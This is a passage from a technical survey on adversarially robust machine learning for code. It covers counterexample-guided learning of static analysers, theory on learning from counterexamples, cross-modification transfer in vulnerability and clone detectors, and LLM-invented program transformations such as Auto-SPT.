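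Bielik and colleagues call the second kind "global jumps". These add arguments to calls, add parameters to functions, or change constants, and they may alter what the program does. The 2020 experiment used the same three changes, but there they left every type as it was. In points-to analysis they can change the correct answer, as this example shows for the object that `this` refers to:

```
function isBig(value) { return value >= this.length; }

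dat.filter(isBig);         // this is the global object
dat.filter(isBig, 42);     // this is a new object containing 42
dat.filter(isBig, dat);    // this is dat
```

Here `dat` is an array, and `filter` calls `isBig` on each of its elements. An optional second argument to `filter` sets the value of `this`, so adding `42` to the first call produces a corner case that the original program didn't contain. To get the new answer, the software runs the modified program and records which object `this` refers to. Bielik and colleagues call the whole component that modifies programs, runs them and checks the analyser an "oracle".

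This is the kind of automatic discovery called for in the 2020 remark. It depends on being able to run the programs and on the seeds. The modifications on the list aren't designed to introduce calls to new built-in functions, so some seed has to call `filter` before the search can explore its second argument.

### A conformance suite as the corpus

The seeds came from Test262, JavaScript's official conformance suite. It had over 20,000 tests at the time, and the version of Node.js in the experiment could run 15,675 of them. Such a suite is close to the kind of corpus needed for the broad training data approach.

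The first analyser overfitted anyway. Bielik and colleagues inspected its rules and found some that depended on variable names or on a parameter being in a fixed position. A test suite can cover many features and still contain incidental patterns, such as always passing a function's arguments in the same form.

They learned separate rules for 11 built-in functions that affect `this`. These are six of them:

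| Function | Seed examples | Counterexamples found | Branches in the final rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| `call()` | 26 | 372 | 18 |
| `apply()` | 6 | 182 | 10 |
| `find()` | 53 | 73 | 6 |
| `map()` | 315 | 64 | 6 |
| `filter()` | 408 | 76 | 6 |
| `forEach()` | 604 | 177 | 5 |

The search found about 30 counterexamples per seed for `apply()`, but only one for every five seeds for `map()`. The larger number of seeds for `map()` may not explain this difference, because `call()` and `apply()` also need more complicated rules, which leave more room for mistakes. The last four functions in the table treat `this` in very similar ways, and among them extra seeds didn't reduce the number of counterexamples. `filter()` had almost eight times as many seeds as `find()` and needed about as many counterexamples, while `forEach()` had the most seeds and needed the most counterexamples.

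Bielik and colleagues also learned rules for allocation sites, the places where a program creates a new object. One corner case is `new Object(obj)`, which appears to create an object but returns the existing `obj`. They started with 134,721 examples, and the search for counterexamples added only 905 over 99 rounds. The final rules had 135 branches, including one for `new Object(obj)`.

### Guided and blind search

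Finding counterexamples took more time than learning from them. For the functions that affect `this`, searching took 10 minutes on average and synthesis took 4. The search would have taken much longer without guidance from the analyser. The search recorded which parts of the syntax tree determined the branch that the analyser took, then modified those parts. For the bad rule in the two-line example, one such part is the statement before the assignment.

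Bielik and colleagues compared this guided search with a blind search that picked a program at random and applied every modification to it. Early in training, when errors were easy to find, the guided search tried an average of 13 programs before finding a counterexample, and the blind search tried 146. For the hard corner cases that remained later, the guided search averaged 130 programs and the blind search more than 3,000. The guided search was therefore about 11 times as efficient at first and at least 23 times as efficient later.

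A neural network has no explicit branches to record, so a search has to make do with the rougher guidance of gradients.

### The small dataset against the large one

For the main comparison, Bielik and colleagues applied every modification to every seed program to make a large dataset. The small dataset was the one that the loop had built up by the end, and it was about a hundredth of the size. They trained an analyser on each and tested it on the other:

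| Trained on | Tested on | Precise | Unsound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small dataset, with counterexamples | Large dataset | about 99.9% | none |
| Large dataset, all modifications | Small dataset | 70.1% | 29.1% |

In the first test, the remaining answers were all "could be anything". In the second, the analyser trained on the large dataset had not learned rules that hold for almost a third of the small one. Bielik and colleagues concluded that the small dataset contains cases critical for learning a correct analysis. That seems right, but it's less clear that the search made the difference.

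The tests were not equally hard. The small dataset contains programs that had already fooled some version of the analyser, while most of the large one consists of routine variations, so a score of 70.1% on the small dataset doesn't mean 70.1% on ordinary code. However, the search chose the programs in the small dataset to fool earlier analysers from the loop, not the one trained on the large dataset. They fooled that analyser too, which suggests they are difficult in general.

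An analyser is guaranteed to give no unsound answers on the examples it was trained on, so the examples behind the 29.1% can't have been in the large dataset. That dataset, described as "every modification of every program", therefore left out a substantial part of what the loop had found.

The likely reason is that the loop adds each counterexample to the data, where the search can modify it again. Over many rounds this can build long chains of modifications, whereas the large dataset seems to contain only programs one modification away from a seed. Bielik and colleagues don't report how long the chains were. Different choices of constants may also explain some of the missing examples.

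The 11 functions had 2,080 seed examples and 1,368 counterexamples. If the percentages pool all the functions, the 29.1% failure rate means the analyser failed on about 1,000 of these 3,448 examples. If it was also sound on the seeds, it failed on nearly three-quarters of the counterexamples.

So the small dataset had two possible advantages. A search had selected its programs for being informative, and some of them were further from the seeds. Two more training sets, which Bielik and colleagues did not try, would separate these effects. One would contain randomly chosen programs with several modifications each, and the other counterexamples only one step from a seed. If training on the random programs worked as well as the loop, making several modifications would be enough and the search would be unnecessary.

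Counterexamples may also have a weaker effect in neural networks. The synthesiser keeps adding branches until every example fits or no condition helps, so a single counterexample can force a new rule. Training a network lowers its average loss, which one example among hundreds of thousands hardly affects. The comparison by Dong and colleagues is probably more relevant to networks, and in it a random selection of modified programs already gave about two-thirds of the improvement.

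### A replication on ordinary code

Both datasets came from the conformance suite, so comparing them couldn't show how well the rules work on ordinary programs. Knilling's master's thesis at the Technical University of Munich, *Learning a Static Analyzer from Code* (2021), tested this for allocation sites. Knilling had no access to the original code or data, so he rewrote the system and extracted 125,130 examples from a newer version of Test262.

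An analyser trained on 80% of these examples, without any counterexamples, was right on 98.02% of the rest. Knilling then trained another on all the examples and tested it on 146 lines of other code, most of them from two popular open-source projects. It was right on 111 lines, or 76%. The two scores aren't fully comparable, because the first counts single positions in a program and the second counts whole lines. But some of the errors were basic. It predicted that `const PORT = argv.p || 3000` creates an object and that importing a module doesn't.

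It also got `new Object(obj)` wrong, although the training data covers that case. Adding more examples from the same suite steadily improved the score on held-out parts of the suite, but not on the other code.

Counterexamples didn't help either. The number of correct lines rose from 111 to 115 after the first round of the loop, then fell to 100 by the fifth, while the number of branches grew from 3,274 to 8,698. Knilling expected counterexamples to replace over-specific rules with general ones, but the synthesiser seems to have added more over-specific rules to handle the counterexamples.

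Knilling's replication doesn't refute the 2016 result. He used a different method to choose conditions, and his rules had 24 times as many branches as the original ones before the loop started. He also added up to 10,000 examples per round, while the original search added about nine, so his test was closer to enlarging the dataset in bulk than to correcting particular mistakes. He also warns that his code may contain bugs. But the replication suggests that counterexamples help only if the learner responds to them with a more general rule.

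### Drawn examples and sought counterexamples in theory

Learning theory allows a cleaner comparison, but only under strong assumptions. *Queries and Concept Learning* (Angluin, 1988) studies learners that must identify an unknown set, such as all pairs of poker hands in which the first beats the second. In an equivalence query, the learner proposes a set and receives either "yes" or a counterexample, which is an item that the proposed set wrongly includes or leaves out. The learner must succeed even if it always receives the least helpful counterexample.

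The alternative is to draw items at random, each with its correct classification. A learner that does this only has to be approximately right. With probability at least 1 − δ, its error rate on further items from the same source must be at most ε.

Angluin proves that random examples can replace equivalence queries if an approximate answer is good enough. Instead of making its i-th query, the learner draws

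```
q_i  =  (1/ε) · ( ln(1/δ) + i · ln 2 )
```

examples, rounded up, and treats any that its proposal gets wrong as a counterexample. If there are none, it stops. For an error rate of 1 in 10,000 and 95% confidence, the first check takes about 37,000 examples and the 99th takes about 716,000. Even then, the learner could be wrong every time it meets a corner case that occurs in 1 program in 100,000, because such a case is too rare to push the error rate over the limit.

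Learning from counterexamples can be far less efficient than learning from random examples. Suppose the unknown set contains only one of the 1,048,576 possible strings of 20 bits, and the learner may propose only one string at a time. In the worst case, the reply to each wrong guess rules out only that string, so the learner may need 1,048,575 queries. The number of random examples it needs grows only in proportion to the length of the strings, partly because it is allowed to ignore a string that almost never comes up.

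The learner needs far fewer queries if it may propose any set. It can propose the set of items that more than half of the remaining candidates contain, so that every counterexample eliminates at least half of those candidates. For a million candidates, 20 queries are enough. In this example, the first proposal would be the empty set, and the only possible counterexample would be the string itself. How much the learner gains from a counterexample therefore depends on its proposal as well as on the quality of the search.

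Angluin's model also assumes that a "yes" answer is reliable. In the 2016 loop, a search that finds no error doesn't prove there is none. The calculation for random examples doesn't apply to this search either, because it doesn't draw its programs from the source of ordinary programs.

### Training on every modified version

The large dataset in the 2016 experiment corresponds to training on every modified version of every example, a method that Shao, Montasser and Blum (2022) analysed in *A Theory of PAC Learnability under Transformation Invariances*. They assume that modifications never change the right answer and, for most of their results, that every modification can be undone. Renaming meets both conditions, but global jumps can change the right answer. Their results concern accuracy on unmodified data, not robustness.

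Whether this method helps depends on what the model can represent. If some available model is right on all the original and modified examples, training on all of them helps, though it doesn't make the best use of them. When classifying a new item, a better learner also uses the fact that the item and its modified versions must all have the same answer.

If the best available model is right only on the original data, adding every modified program to the training data can do harm. We can adapt an example from Shao and colleagues to code. Suppose that a very simple model uses only whether a parameter's name starts with `is`, and training has to choose between two rules: these parameters are booleans and all others are not, or the reverse. If the first rule is always right in ordinary programs, one example is enough to choose it. But if the training data contains every parameter under both kinds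 of name, with its correct type, each rule is wrong half the time and the data gives no reason to prefer either. Shao and colleagues prove that this kind of training can need more examples than ordinary training by an arbitrarily large factor.

The analyser trained on counterexamples shows that the rule language in the 2016 experiment could express good rules for the modified programs, so this theory gives no reason to think that training on every modification was harmful in that experiment. The programs missing from the large dataset are a more likely explanation for the 29.1%.

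### When nobody can list the modifications

*Adversarially Robust Learning with Unknown Perturbation Sets* (Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro, 2021) addresses a problem closer to the 2020 remark: how a learner can become robust without being given the set of allowed modifications. The learner receives ordinary labelled examples and can call an attack procedure. Given a model and an example, a perfect attack either returns a modified version of the example that the model gets wrong or confirms that none exists.

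Their simplest algorithm goes through the training examples again and again. It corrects the model after every successful attack and stops when it completes a full pass without one. If some available model is right on all modified versions, the algorithm needs roughly

```
examples      ≈  ( L + ln(1/δ) ) / ε
attack calls  ≈  L · examples
```

with constant factors left out. Here ε limits the share of examples that some modification can break, and L is the Littlestone dimension of the class of available models. This is the largest number of mistakes that an adversary can force on the best possible learner when it sees one item at a time.

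A second algorithm needs far fewer examples for many classes of model, but the number of attack calls may grow exponentially with the complexity of the class. Searching for counterexamples can therefore partly make up for a lack of data.

More data can't fully replace searching for counterexamples. Montasser and colleagues prove that some attack calls can be necessary even with perfect knowledge of the distribution of ordinary examples, which is like having an unlimited corpus. Suppose a model divides a line into a left part and a right part, and all ordinary examples lie at the two ends. The modifications can move left examples inwards as far as some unknown point, and right examples inwards to just right of it. No number of ordinary examples reveals where this point is, but every successful attack shows that the current boundary is too far to one side.

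For n possible boundaries, the theorem requires about ½ · log₂ n attack calls, or 10 for a million boundaries. It therefore shows that some searching is necessary, but not that a lot is. It also describes a worst case, in which the ordinary examples contain no trace of the modifications. A real corpus contains programs with odd names and useless statements, so collecting more real code would reveal more about the modifications than it does in that worst case.

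Perfect attacks are generally impractical for code because the worst sequence of modifications is so hard to find. For an imperfect attack, Montasser and colleagues can guarantee only that the finished model will withstand that same attack on new examples. A stronger attack might succeed much more often. Ordinary adversarial training of neural networks had no such guarantee when they wrote. They leave open when protection against one attack extends to another.

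## Whether robustness carries over to new kinds of modification

The modification space Δ(x) can be less complete if protection against one kind of modification extends to others. A few simple rules would be enough if training on renamed variables also made a model robust to inserted code, reordered parameters and every other change. But if training protects only against the modifications it uses, someone has to supply a rule for every kind of change the model will encounter.

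Testing whether robustness carries over requires held-out modifications, which are kinds of modification used in testing but not in training. Many experiments that report better robustness have none. The CodeFort experiments, for example, used the same kinds for training and testing.

### Reading a train-by-test table

The simplest design trains one model on each kind of modification and tests every model on every kind. The accuracies in this table are invented:

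| Trained on | Tested on unmodified code | Tested on renamed code | Tested on code with dead code added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified code | 80 | 70 | 66 |
| Renamed code | 79 | 78 | 67 |
| Code with dead code added | 80 | 76 | 77 |

Each score should be compared with the one at the top of its column. Training on renamed code raises accuracy on renamed code by 8 points, but on dead code by only 1, so this model has mostly become familiar with renaming. Training on dead code raises accuracy on dead code by 11 points and on renamed code by 6, so part of what that model learned is general. We can express this as a ratio:

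```
transfer from A to B  =  ( S(A,B) − S(none,B) )  /  ( S(B,B) − S(none,B) )
```

Here S(A,B) is the score of a model trained on A and tested on B. A transfer of 1 means training on A protects against B as much as training on B does. Zero means it doesn't help, and a negative value means it does harm. In the invented table, transfer is 0.09 from renaming to dead code and 0.75 from dead code to renaming.

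### Six models and eleven modifications

Risse and Böhme (2023), in *Uncovering the Limits of Machine Learning for Automatic Vulnerability Detection*, applied this design to models that decide whether a function contains a security flaw. They tested GraphCodeBERT and five of the best models with public code from a popular leaderboard (UniXcoder, CoTexT, VulBERTa, PLBart and CodeBERT). They used two datasets. The first, from the CodeXGLUE benchmark, has 26,400 C functions from two open-source projects, of which 45.6% are labelled "vulnerable". The second, VulDeePecker, contains C and C++ code from public collections of known flaws. Because vulnerable code is a minority there, they scored models on it by F1, which combines the share of warnings that are correct with the share of flaws found.

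Ten of the eleven modifications make one kind of edit:

- rename the parameters, or rename the function
- reorder the parameters, or move the function's body into a new function
- insert code that never runs, a comment, or white space
- define a new function that returns nothing, and call it
- remove all comments
- paste in code from the training set as a comment

The eleventh applies one of these ten, chosen at random, to each function. For each modification, the procedure is:

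1. Train a model on the ordinary training set and record its score on the ordinary test set.
2. Modify every test function and record how many points this model loses.
3. Apply the same modification to every training function, train a new model, and record how far its score on the modified test set falls short of the score in step 1.
4. Test the new model in the same way on each of the other ten modifications.

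With eleven modifications, this gives 11 pairs in which training and testing match and 110 in which they differ. The table shows the averages over all six models:

| | CodeXGLUE (accuracy) | VulDeePecker (F1) |
|---|---|---|
| Score on unmodified code, ordinary training | 65.7 | 87.2 |
| Points lost, ordinary training | 2.5 | 4.3 |
| Points lost, trained on the tested modification | 0.7 | 0.8 |
| Points lost, trained on a different modification | 3.2 | 5.9 |

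Training on the tested modification recovered 1.8 points on CodeXGLUE and 3.5 on VulDeePecker, while training on a different one lowered performance by a further 0.7 and 1.6 points, respectively. Transfer was about −0.4 on CodeXGLUE and −0.5 on VulDeePecker.

The paper's headline percentages make these effects look larger. Matching training restored 69.0% and 66.2% of the lost score, and mismatched training made the loss 30.2% and 77.5% larger. But an extra 1.6 points on a loss of 4.3 is an increase of 37%, not 77.5%. The paper seems to have averaged each model's own percentage, which gives a lot of weight to models whose losses were small to begin with. On VulDeePecker, CoTexT's loss grew from 0.6 to 2.0 points, an increase of more than 200%. GraphCodeBERT and VulBERTa started with the largest losses, and mismatched training slightly reduced them, from 9.3 to 9.1 points and from 8.2 to 7.3.

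On CodeXGLUE the extra loss is small but consistent, between 0.5 and 0.8 points for every model. The average is 0.7 points, or about 19 of the 2,700 test functions. The labels are also unreliable. When Risse and Böhme checked 100 functions labelled vulnerable, they found a flaw in 68, found none in 23, and couldn't decide on the other 9. They expect these errors to affect the absolute scores more than the comparisons between training methods, which seems reasonable because the wrong labels are the same for every method.

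I think the results are good evidence that training on one modification didn't protect these models against the others in general. They are weaker evidence that this training made the models more fragile.

The averages may also hide some transfer between similar modifications. For instance, the paper counts renaming the parameters and renaming the function as different modifications, and it doesn't report results for such pairs separately.

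For each tested modification, Risse and Böhme also trained models on CodeXGLUE functions that had each received one of the other nine modifications at random. This recovered part of the lost accuracy, more than training on a single different modification but less than training on the tested one. They had expected this, because the set contains groups of similar modifications, such as those that add comments. The gain could therefore come from variety in general or only from modifications similar to the tested one. To find out which, someone would have to leave a whole group of similar modifications out of training at a time, such as all those that affect comments.

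### Why mismatched training might do harm

Risse and Böhme conclude that the models overfit to features that the modification introduces. For example, if every training function contains a block of code that never runs, a model can learn to ignore similar blocks. This helps when the test functions contain the same kind of block, but not when their parameters are reordered.

This is a plausible reason for the lack of transfer, but it doesn't fully explain why the scores fell below those of ordinary training. A simpler cause may be that the modified training sets contained no unmodified functions. For example, a model trained on functions without comments sees no comments during this training. If the test renames the parameters but keeps the comments, both the renamed parameters and the comments are unfamiliar to the model.

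An appendix to the paper supports this explanation. The models trained on other modifications lose about as much accuracy as ordinarily trained models when the test set is modified. This suggests that most of the accuracy gap between them was already present on the unmodified test set. Keeping the original programs in the training data, as Ramakrishnan and colleagues did, might remove the harm, but it wouldn't by itself make robustness carry over to new modifications.

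### Vulnerable functions and their patches

A model can become robust to label-preserving modifications by becoming less sensitive to small edits, which is a problem when a small edit removes a security flaw. Risse and Böhme therefore built a second test from 13,100 vulnerable CodeXGLUE functions and the patched version of each.

The six models, trained on the ordinary dataset, averaged 65.7% accuracy on the ordinary test set but only 43.4% on the pairs, where guessing would give 50%. The best model reached 52.7% on the pairs. Models trained on such pairs averaged 59.8% on new pairs and 55.9% on the ordinary test set, so this training didn't carry over well either.

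CodeBERT must have been reacting to something in at least some of the patches. A model that ignored them and gave both versions of every function the same answer would score exactly 50%, but CodeBERT scored 29.4%, which means that it mislabelled both versions in at least 41% of the pairs. One guess is that it associates vulnerable code with things that patches often add, such as extra checks.

This result also makes the modification scores harder to interpret. The models scored only 2.5 points lower on modified CodeXGLUE functions, but they were relying on clues that have little to do with the flaws. Training such a model to be more stable may only make it rely on those clues more consistently.

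### Transfer within one family

Several earlier studies found that training a model on one attack protects it against another. Risse and Böhme point out that those studies used similar kinds of change for training and testing, such as two methods of renaming variables.

*Code Difference Guided Adversarial Example Generation for Deep Code Models* (2023) provides a full train-by-test table for three attacks, averaged over five tasks and three small models. All three attacks can rename variables. ALERT does only that, while CODA, the paper's own attack, also rewrites code structure. The researchers ran each attack on one half of the test programs to get extra training data and on the other half to get adversarial examples for testing. The table shows what percentage of those examples the retrained models got right:

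| Trained on examples from | Tested on CARROT | Tested on ALERT | Tested on CODA |
|---|---|---|---|
| CARROT | 56.4 | 51.6 | 49.7 |
| ALERT | 46.6 | 58.9 | 58.2 |
| CODA | 62.2 | 65.7 | 74.0 |

The original models scored zero on these examples, which makes transfer easy to calculate. It ranges from 0.67 (trained on CARROT, tested on CODA) to 1.11 (trained on CODA, tested on ALERT). Training on CODA protected against each of the other two attacks better than training on that attack itself, probably because CODA finds more of the models' mistakes.

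These values are probably too high, though. Retraining changes a model's answers on borderline cases even if the new data teaches it nothing about renaming, and when the starting score is zero, any such change can only count as an improvement. A row for models retrained on additional unmodified programs would show how large this effect is, but the table doesn't have one. The same problem affects the finding in *Adversarial Attacks on Code Models with Discriminative Graph Patterns* that training on inserted code protected against ALERT's renamings about as well as training on the renamings did. Without this problem, that finding would look like transfer between families.

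A fresh attack on the retrained model is a harder test. ALERT's developers, in *Natural Attack for Pre-trained Models of Code* (2022), retrained CodeBERT on ALERT's examples and reported that its accuracy on ALERT's earlier examples rose by about 88%. *A Black-Box Attack on Code Models via Representation Nearest Neighbor Search* (2023) then attacked these hardened models with two other renaming methods, MHM and its own RNNS. The table shows the share of attacks that succeeded, so lower is better:

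| Task | RNNS, ordinary CodeBERT | RNNS, hardened | MHM, ordinary CodeBERT | MHM, hardened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detect programs that do the same job | 46.5% | 12.9% | 39.7% | 28.2% |
| Identify the author | 73.4% | 51.9% | 64.7% | 43.3% |
| Detect security flaws | 69.2% | 95.4% | 50.5% | 92.2% |

The hardening helped on two tasks, but on the third it seems to have made the model much easier to fool. The ordinary and hardened models came from different research teams, so other differences in their training may have contributed. Still, a model that withstands one way of choosing variable names can fail almost every time against another.

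Training on RNNS's examples gave better but still uneven protection. On the security-flaw task, it roughly halved the success rates of MHM and ALERT. On the task of identifying the problem that a Java program solves, it cut MHM's success rate from 74.0% to 6.7%, but ALERT's only from 50.5% to 42.9%.

Renaming therefore varies by method. In the flaw-detection task, MHM's replacement names average almost ten characters, while those chosen by ALERT and RNNS average about five. A model can adapt to one style of name without becoming robust to renaming in general.

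Training against a weak search can protect against a stronger one that uses the same rules. For example, models trained on single modifications withstood sequences of five fairly well. But this protection isn't guaranteed. In *Adversarial Deep Learning for Robust Detection of Binary Encoded Malware* (2018), every training method made the model resistant to the attack used in training, and all but one left it weak against at least one other attack.

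More recently, *Towards Effective Black-Box Adversarial Attacks on Deep Code Models* compared training on its own attack, which combines renaming with structural changes, with training on several others. In detecting programs that do the same job, training on some of the other attacks gave the best protection against those same attacks, but training on the combined attack gave high protection against all of them. Together with the results for CODA and the random mixture, this suggests that training on a broader set of modifications protects against more kinds of modification, though not all.

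### What the model reads

Whether two modifications belong to the same family depends partly on the model, as a study of compiled programs shows. *Fool Me If You Can* (Kim et al., 2026) tested six models that decide whether two pieces of machine code do the same thing. Security analysts use such models to find known flaws or malware in programs whose source code they don't have. The study applied eight kinds of behaviour-preserving modification to 620 programs, producing 9,565 modified versions.

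Genius and BinShot had almost opposite weaknesses. Genius reads a control-flow graph, which records which blocks of instructions can run after which others, while BinShot reads the instructions in the order they appear in the file. Moving the blocks within the file without changing the order in which they run lowered Genius's recall (the share of matching pairs it recognised) only from 0.952 to 0.907, but lowered BinShot's from 0.972 to 0.036. Flattening, which rewrites a function's control flow as one large switch statement, lowered Genius's recall by 0.673, but BinShot was relatively robust to this and other changes made by the same tool.

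Even two modifications that a programmer would probably both call "useless code" had different effects on Genius. When Uhm and colleagues inserted instructions that cancel each other out, Genius's score hardly changed, because the graph it depends on kept its shape. Inserting junk code with a jump over it did lower the score, because the jump adds a new block to the graph.

Uhm and colleagues didn't retrain any of the models on modified programs, so their results can't show whether training on some modifications makes a model robust to others. But they show that if models are tested on only a few modifications, their ranking can be the reverse of what other modifications would give.

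For source code, UniXcoder's robustness differed between two studies. In *Revisiting Pre-trained Language Models for Vulnerability Detection*, it lost an average of only 0.1% when branches, loops and comparison operators were changed. In the CodeXGLUE experiment by Risse and Böhme, which mostly used other kinds of change, it lost 4.3 points, more than any of the other five models. The studies also used different training data, but UniXcoder was unusually sensitive to inserted comments, which the first study didn't test.

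The machine-code study also shows why it matters to make new adversarial examples for each retrained model. Uhm and colleagues searched for short sequences of instructions that would make BinShot classify two different functions as similar. When they could add up to 100 instructions, they succeeded at least 98.9% of the time. The other five models, tested on sequences made for BinShot, still classified 86% to 97% of the pairs correctly on average. An adversarial example is partly specific to the model it was made for, so a retrained model may pass a test on old examples just because it differs from the original model.

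### Large language models

The models in the Risse and Böhme study are small and several years old, and there is much less evidence about transfer in large language models. Most studies of these larger models modify only the test programs. *Do Fine-Tuned LLMs Understand Vulnerabilities?* (2026), for example, adds unreachable code, unused functions and white space to the test data for fine-tuned versions of Qwen, Llama and DeepSeek. This measures how models with ordinary training handle modified programs, but not whether training on one kind of modification helps with another.

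An average over several modifications, or a single combined score, can hide large changes that cancel out. *A Systematic Study of Code Obfuscation Against LLM-based Vulnerability Detection* (2025) found that some modifications made language models better at finding flaws, because they removed misleading clues. Others made them worse, especially virtualization, which translates a program into instructions for a custom interpreter. Coding agents found more flaws than the general-purpose models but showed both effects. *LLMxCPG* (2025) reports that modifications raised the F1 of its language-model-based detector by 2.1% on one dataset. On another, they lowered the share of warnings that were correct but raised the share of flaws found.

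Liu, Foundjem and colleagues (2026), in *Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models for Code Tasks via Fine-tuning*, came closer to a full table. They changed the wording of programming tasks, rather than the code, using three kinds of typing error, three kinds of word change and three kinds of rephrasing. They trained 198 versions of six models, which had 1 to 7 billion parameters, on different kinds, proportions and amounts of changed text. This training usually reduced the relative loss from such changes by about 4–6% but lowered the share of tasks solved with the original wording by about 1–3%.

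However, when a model was trained on a single kind of change, Liu and colleagues tested it only on the original tasks and on changes at the same level. A model trained on typing errors was tested on other typing errors, but not on synonyms or rephrased sentences. Models trained on mixtures were tested only on the original tasks and on mixtures. The study therefore can't show whether training on typing errors helps a model handle synonyms. The trained models and 26 modified test sets already exist, so getting the missing results would take more testing but no more training.

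## Modifications invented by models

In most experiments so far, people wrote the modification rules and the search only chose among them. If a language model writes the rules, Δ(x) can grow to include new kinds of modification, which is closer to the automatic discovery that Bielik and Vechev had in mind.

In an intermediate approach, Zhu and colleagues used a language model to extract and describe recurring changes that developers had made in 2,047 real commits, and then to apply them to other projects. In *Auto-SPT*, Hooda, Christodorescu and colleagues (2025) had a model invent the modifications as well.

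### Twenty new kinds of rule

Auto-SPT attacks clone detectors, models that predict whether two programs do the same job. The detector receives a program and a modified version of it and outputs the probability that they match. The distance between the two programs is 1 minus this probability. Since the modified program does the same job, the correct distance is 0, and a distance of 1 means the detector is completely wrong.

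The method has three steps:

1. **Design.** Gemini 2.5 Pro reads five Python programs and a list of the modifications it has already proposed. It then has to describe a different one that would work on all five programs. Hooda and colleagues collected 20 descriptions this way.
2. **Implementation.** For each description, the model writes 20 candidate programs, each of which reads a Python program and prints a modified version. The system runs the candidates on 1,000 programs that come with unit tests and keeps the one with the best score.
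3. **Combination.** A beam search applies every rule to the original program, discards the results that fail the tests, and keeps the five with the largest distance. It then applies every rule to those five, and so on for ten rounds.

The score in the second step is

```
score(T) = (1/n) · Σ A( x, T(x) ) · L( x, T(x) )
```

T is the candidate, A is 1 if the modified program passes the tests and 0 if it doesn't, and L is the distance. A candidate that works on 400 of 1,000 programs with an average distance of 0.9 scores 0.36, while one that works on all 1,000 with an average distance of 0.3 scores 0.3. The score can therefore rank a strong rule that often breaks programs above a reliable but weaker one.

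The first two steps took 420 calls to the language model and cost less than $50. After that, the rules are ordinary programs, and applying them takes no further calls.

For comparison, Hooda and colleagues used four rules that the developers of the ReCode benchmark had written by hand. These rename variables, rewrite conditions, exchange `for` and `while` loops, and swap the branches of an `if` statement. The table shows the average distance at the end of the search, so higher numbers mean a stronger attack:

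| Clone detector | 4 hand-written rules | Same 4 kinds, written by the model | Same 4 kinds, 20 implementations | 20 new kinds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeBERT | 0.243 | 0.514 | 0.533 | 0.947 |
| GraphCodeBERT | 0.092 | 0.115 | 0.147 | 0.721 |
| EmbeddingGemma | 0.285 | 0.292 | 0.390 | 0.803 |
| Snowflake Arctic Embed | 0.067 | 0.097 | 0.194 | 0.929 |

The last two columns both use 20 rules, so the number of rules can't explain the difference between them. For CodeBERT, going from 4 to 20 implementations of the old kinds added only 0.019, while replacing them with 20 new kinds added 0.414. The standard deviations are close to the largest possible for these averages, so most distances were near 0 or near 1. An average of 0.947 therefore means that the search fooled CodeBERT on roughly 95% of the programs.

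One of the new rules is called "Modular State Threading with Generator Chaining". Judging by its name, it adds generators to programs that had none, which renaming variables and swapping branches cannot do. A single rule like this can introduce a new construct into every seed program it works on. In clone detection, labeling the modified programs takes almost no extra work because the label applies to the whole program. A type-inference model would still need an oracle to supply types for the expressions that the rule adds.

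The names also suggest that few programmers would make these changes in ordinary work. The changes look more like obfuscation, which matters if the detector has to find disguised malware or copied code. They are weaker evidence of how well the detector handles everyday edits.

### How often the invented rules work

For each rule, Hooda and colleagues counted how many of 1,000 programs it changed without making the tests fail. The counts for the new rules ranged from 11 to 840, with a median of 268, and they total 6,629, or about 6.6 working rules per program. They also report that at least nine of the 20 rules change each program. If both figures describe the same 1,000 programs, at least 26% of the changed programs failed their tests. The beam search discards these programs, but anyone who used the rules without tests would train on many wrong labels.

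For the old kinds, they compared the model's implementations with the hand-written ones:

| Kind of rule | Hand-written | Written by the model |
|---|---|---|
| Rename variables | 989 | 760 |
| Rewrite conditions | 680 | 458 |
| Exchange loops | 621 | 706 |
| Swap branches | 241 | 218 |

They describe the two sets of rules as working on roughly the same number of programs. But the model's rules worked about 15% less often overall, and renaming, which should be the easiest, failed or did nothing on almost a quarter of the programs. Selecting for strength may be part of the reason.

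### Does the theory support more variety?

Auto-SPT comes with a measure of how varied a set of rules is. The diameter of a set T is the largest distance between any two programs that k steps can make from the same original. Its diversity is

```
diversity(T) = diameter(T) / average over t in T of diameter(T without t)
```

Suppose three rules together have a diameter of 0.8, and leaving out each rule in turn gives 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4. The average is 0.6, so the diversity is 0.8/0.6, or about 1.33. If we add a copy of every rule, removing any one rule makes no difference and the diversity falls to 1, although the set is as strong as before. Diversity therefore measures how little the rules duplicate each other. In the experiments, it fell quickly as Hooda and colleagues added more implementations of the four old kinds, but not for the 20 new kinds.

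They also state a bound, according to which the largest distance that k steps can achieve is at most

```
diversity(T_1) · diversity(T_2) · … · diversity(T_k)
```

Each set T_i adds one rule to the set before it. The bound is not well defined as stated, because the lemma doesn't specify the starting set T_0. If T_0 is empty, T_1 contains one rule. With one rule, k steps can make only one program, so the diameter is zero (assuming the detector gives a program a distance of 0 from itself). Calculating the diversity of T_2 then requires dividing by the average diameter of two one-rule sets, which is also zero.

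We could repair this by starting from a larger set, so that every denominator is above zero, but the bound would then be trivial. Removing a rule can never increase the diameter, so every diversity is at least 1, and so is their product. Since a distance can't exceed 1, the bound holds for every set of rules, however weak. The bound therefore can't support the paper's claim that the older rules lack the variety to be strong, although the experimental results do support it, at least for these four detectors.

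### Training on the model's rules

Hooda and colleagues also tested whether their rules make a detector more robust. They trained CodeBERT on data in which each program had a 50% chance of receiving one random modification. Training on the hand-written rules helped mainly against those same rules. Training on the model's versions of the four kinds helped against both the hand-written and the model's versions, but only slightly against the 20 new kinds. This fits Risse and Böhme's finding that robustness seldom carries over to a different kind of modification.

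The study shows that a language model can invent new kinds of modifications that defeat a detector. It didn't train a detector on them, so it doesn't show that such training protects a detector, even against the same modifications. A fairly small next experiment would be to train on ten of the new kinds and test on the other ten.

### BugLab: a learned choice among hand-written bugs

Auto-SPT must preserve a program's behaviour when it modifies the code. Another line of work deliberately breaks programs and trains a model to repair them, so each modification changes the correct answer.

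An early example is BugLab, by Allamanis, Jackson-Flux and Brockschmidt (2021), in *Self-Supervised Bug Detection and Repair*. It trains two networks together. A selector puts a bug into a Python function, and a detector has to find the bug and undo it. The training objective closely resembles the adversarial loss:

```
E_s [ max_ρ ℓ( D( ρ(s) ), ρ⁻¹ ) ]
```

Here, s is a function, ρ is a change that introduces a bug, D is the detector, and the correct answer ρ⁻¹ is the change that reverses ρ. Trying every ρ would take too long, so the selector learns to predict which will be hardest for the detector. It proposes five changes for each function, the detector trains on them, and the selector then trains to prefer the one with the highest loss.

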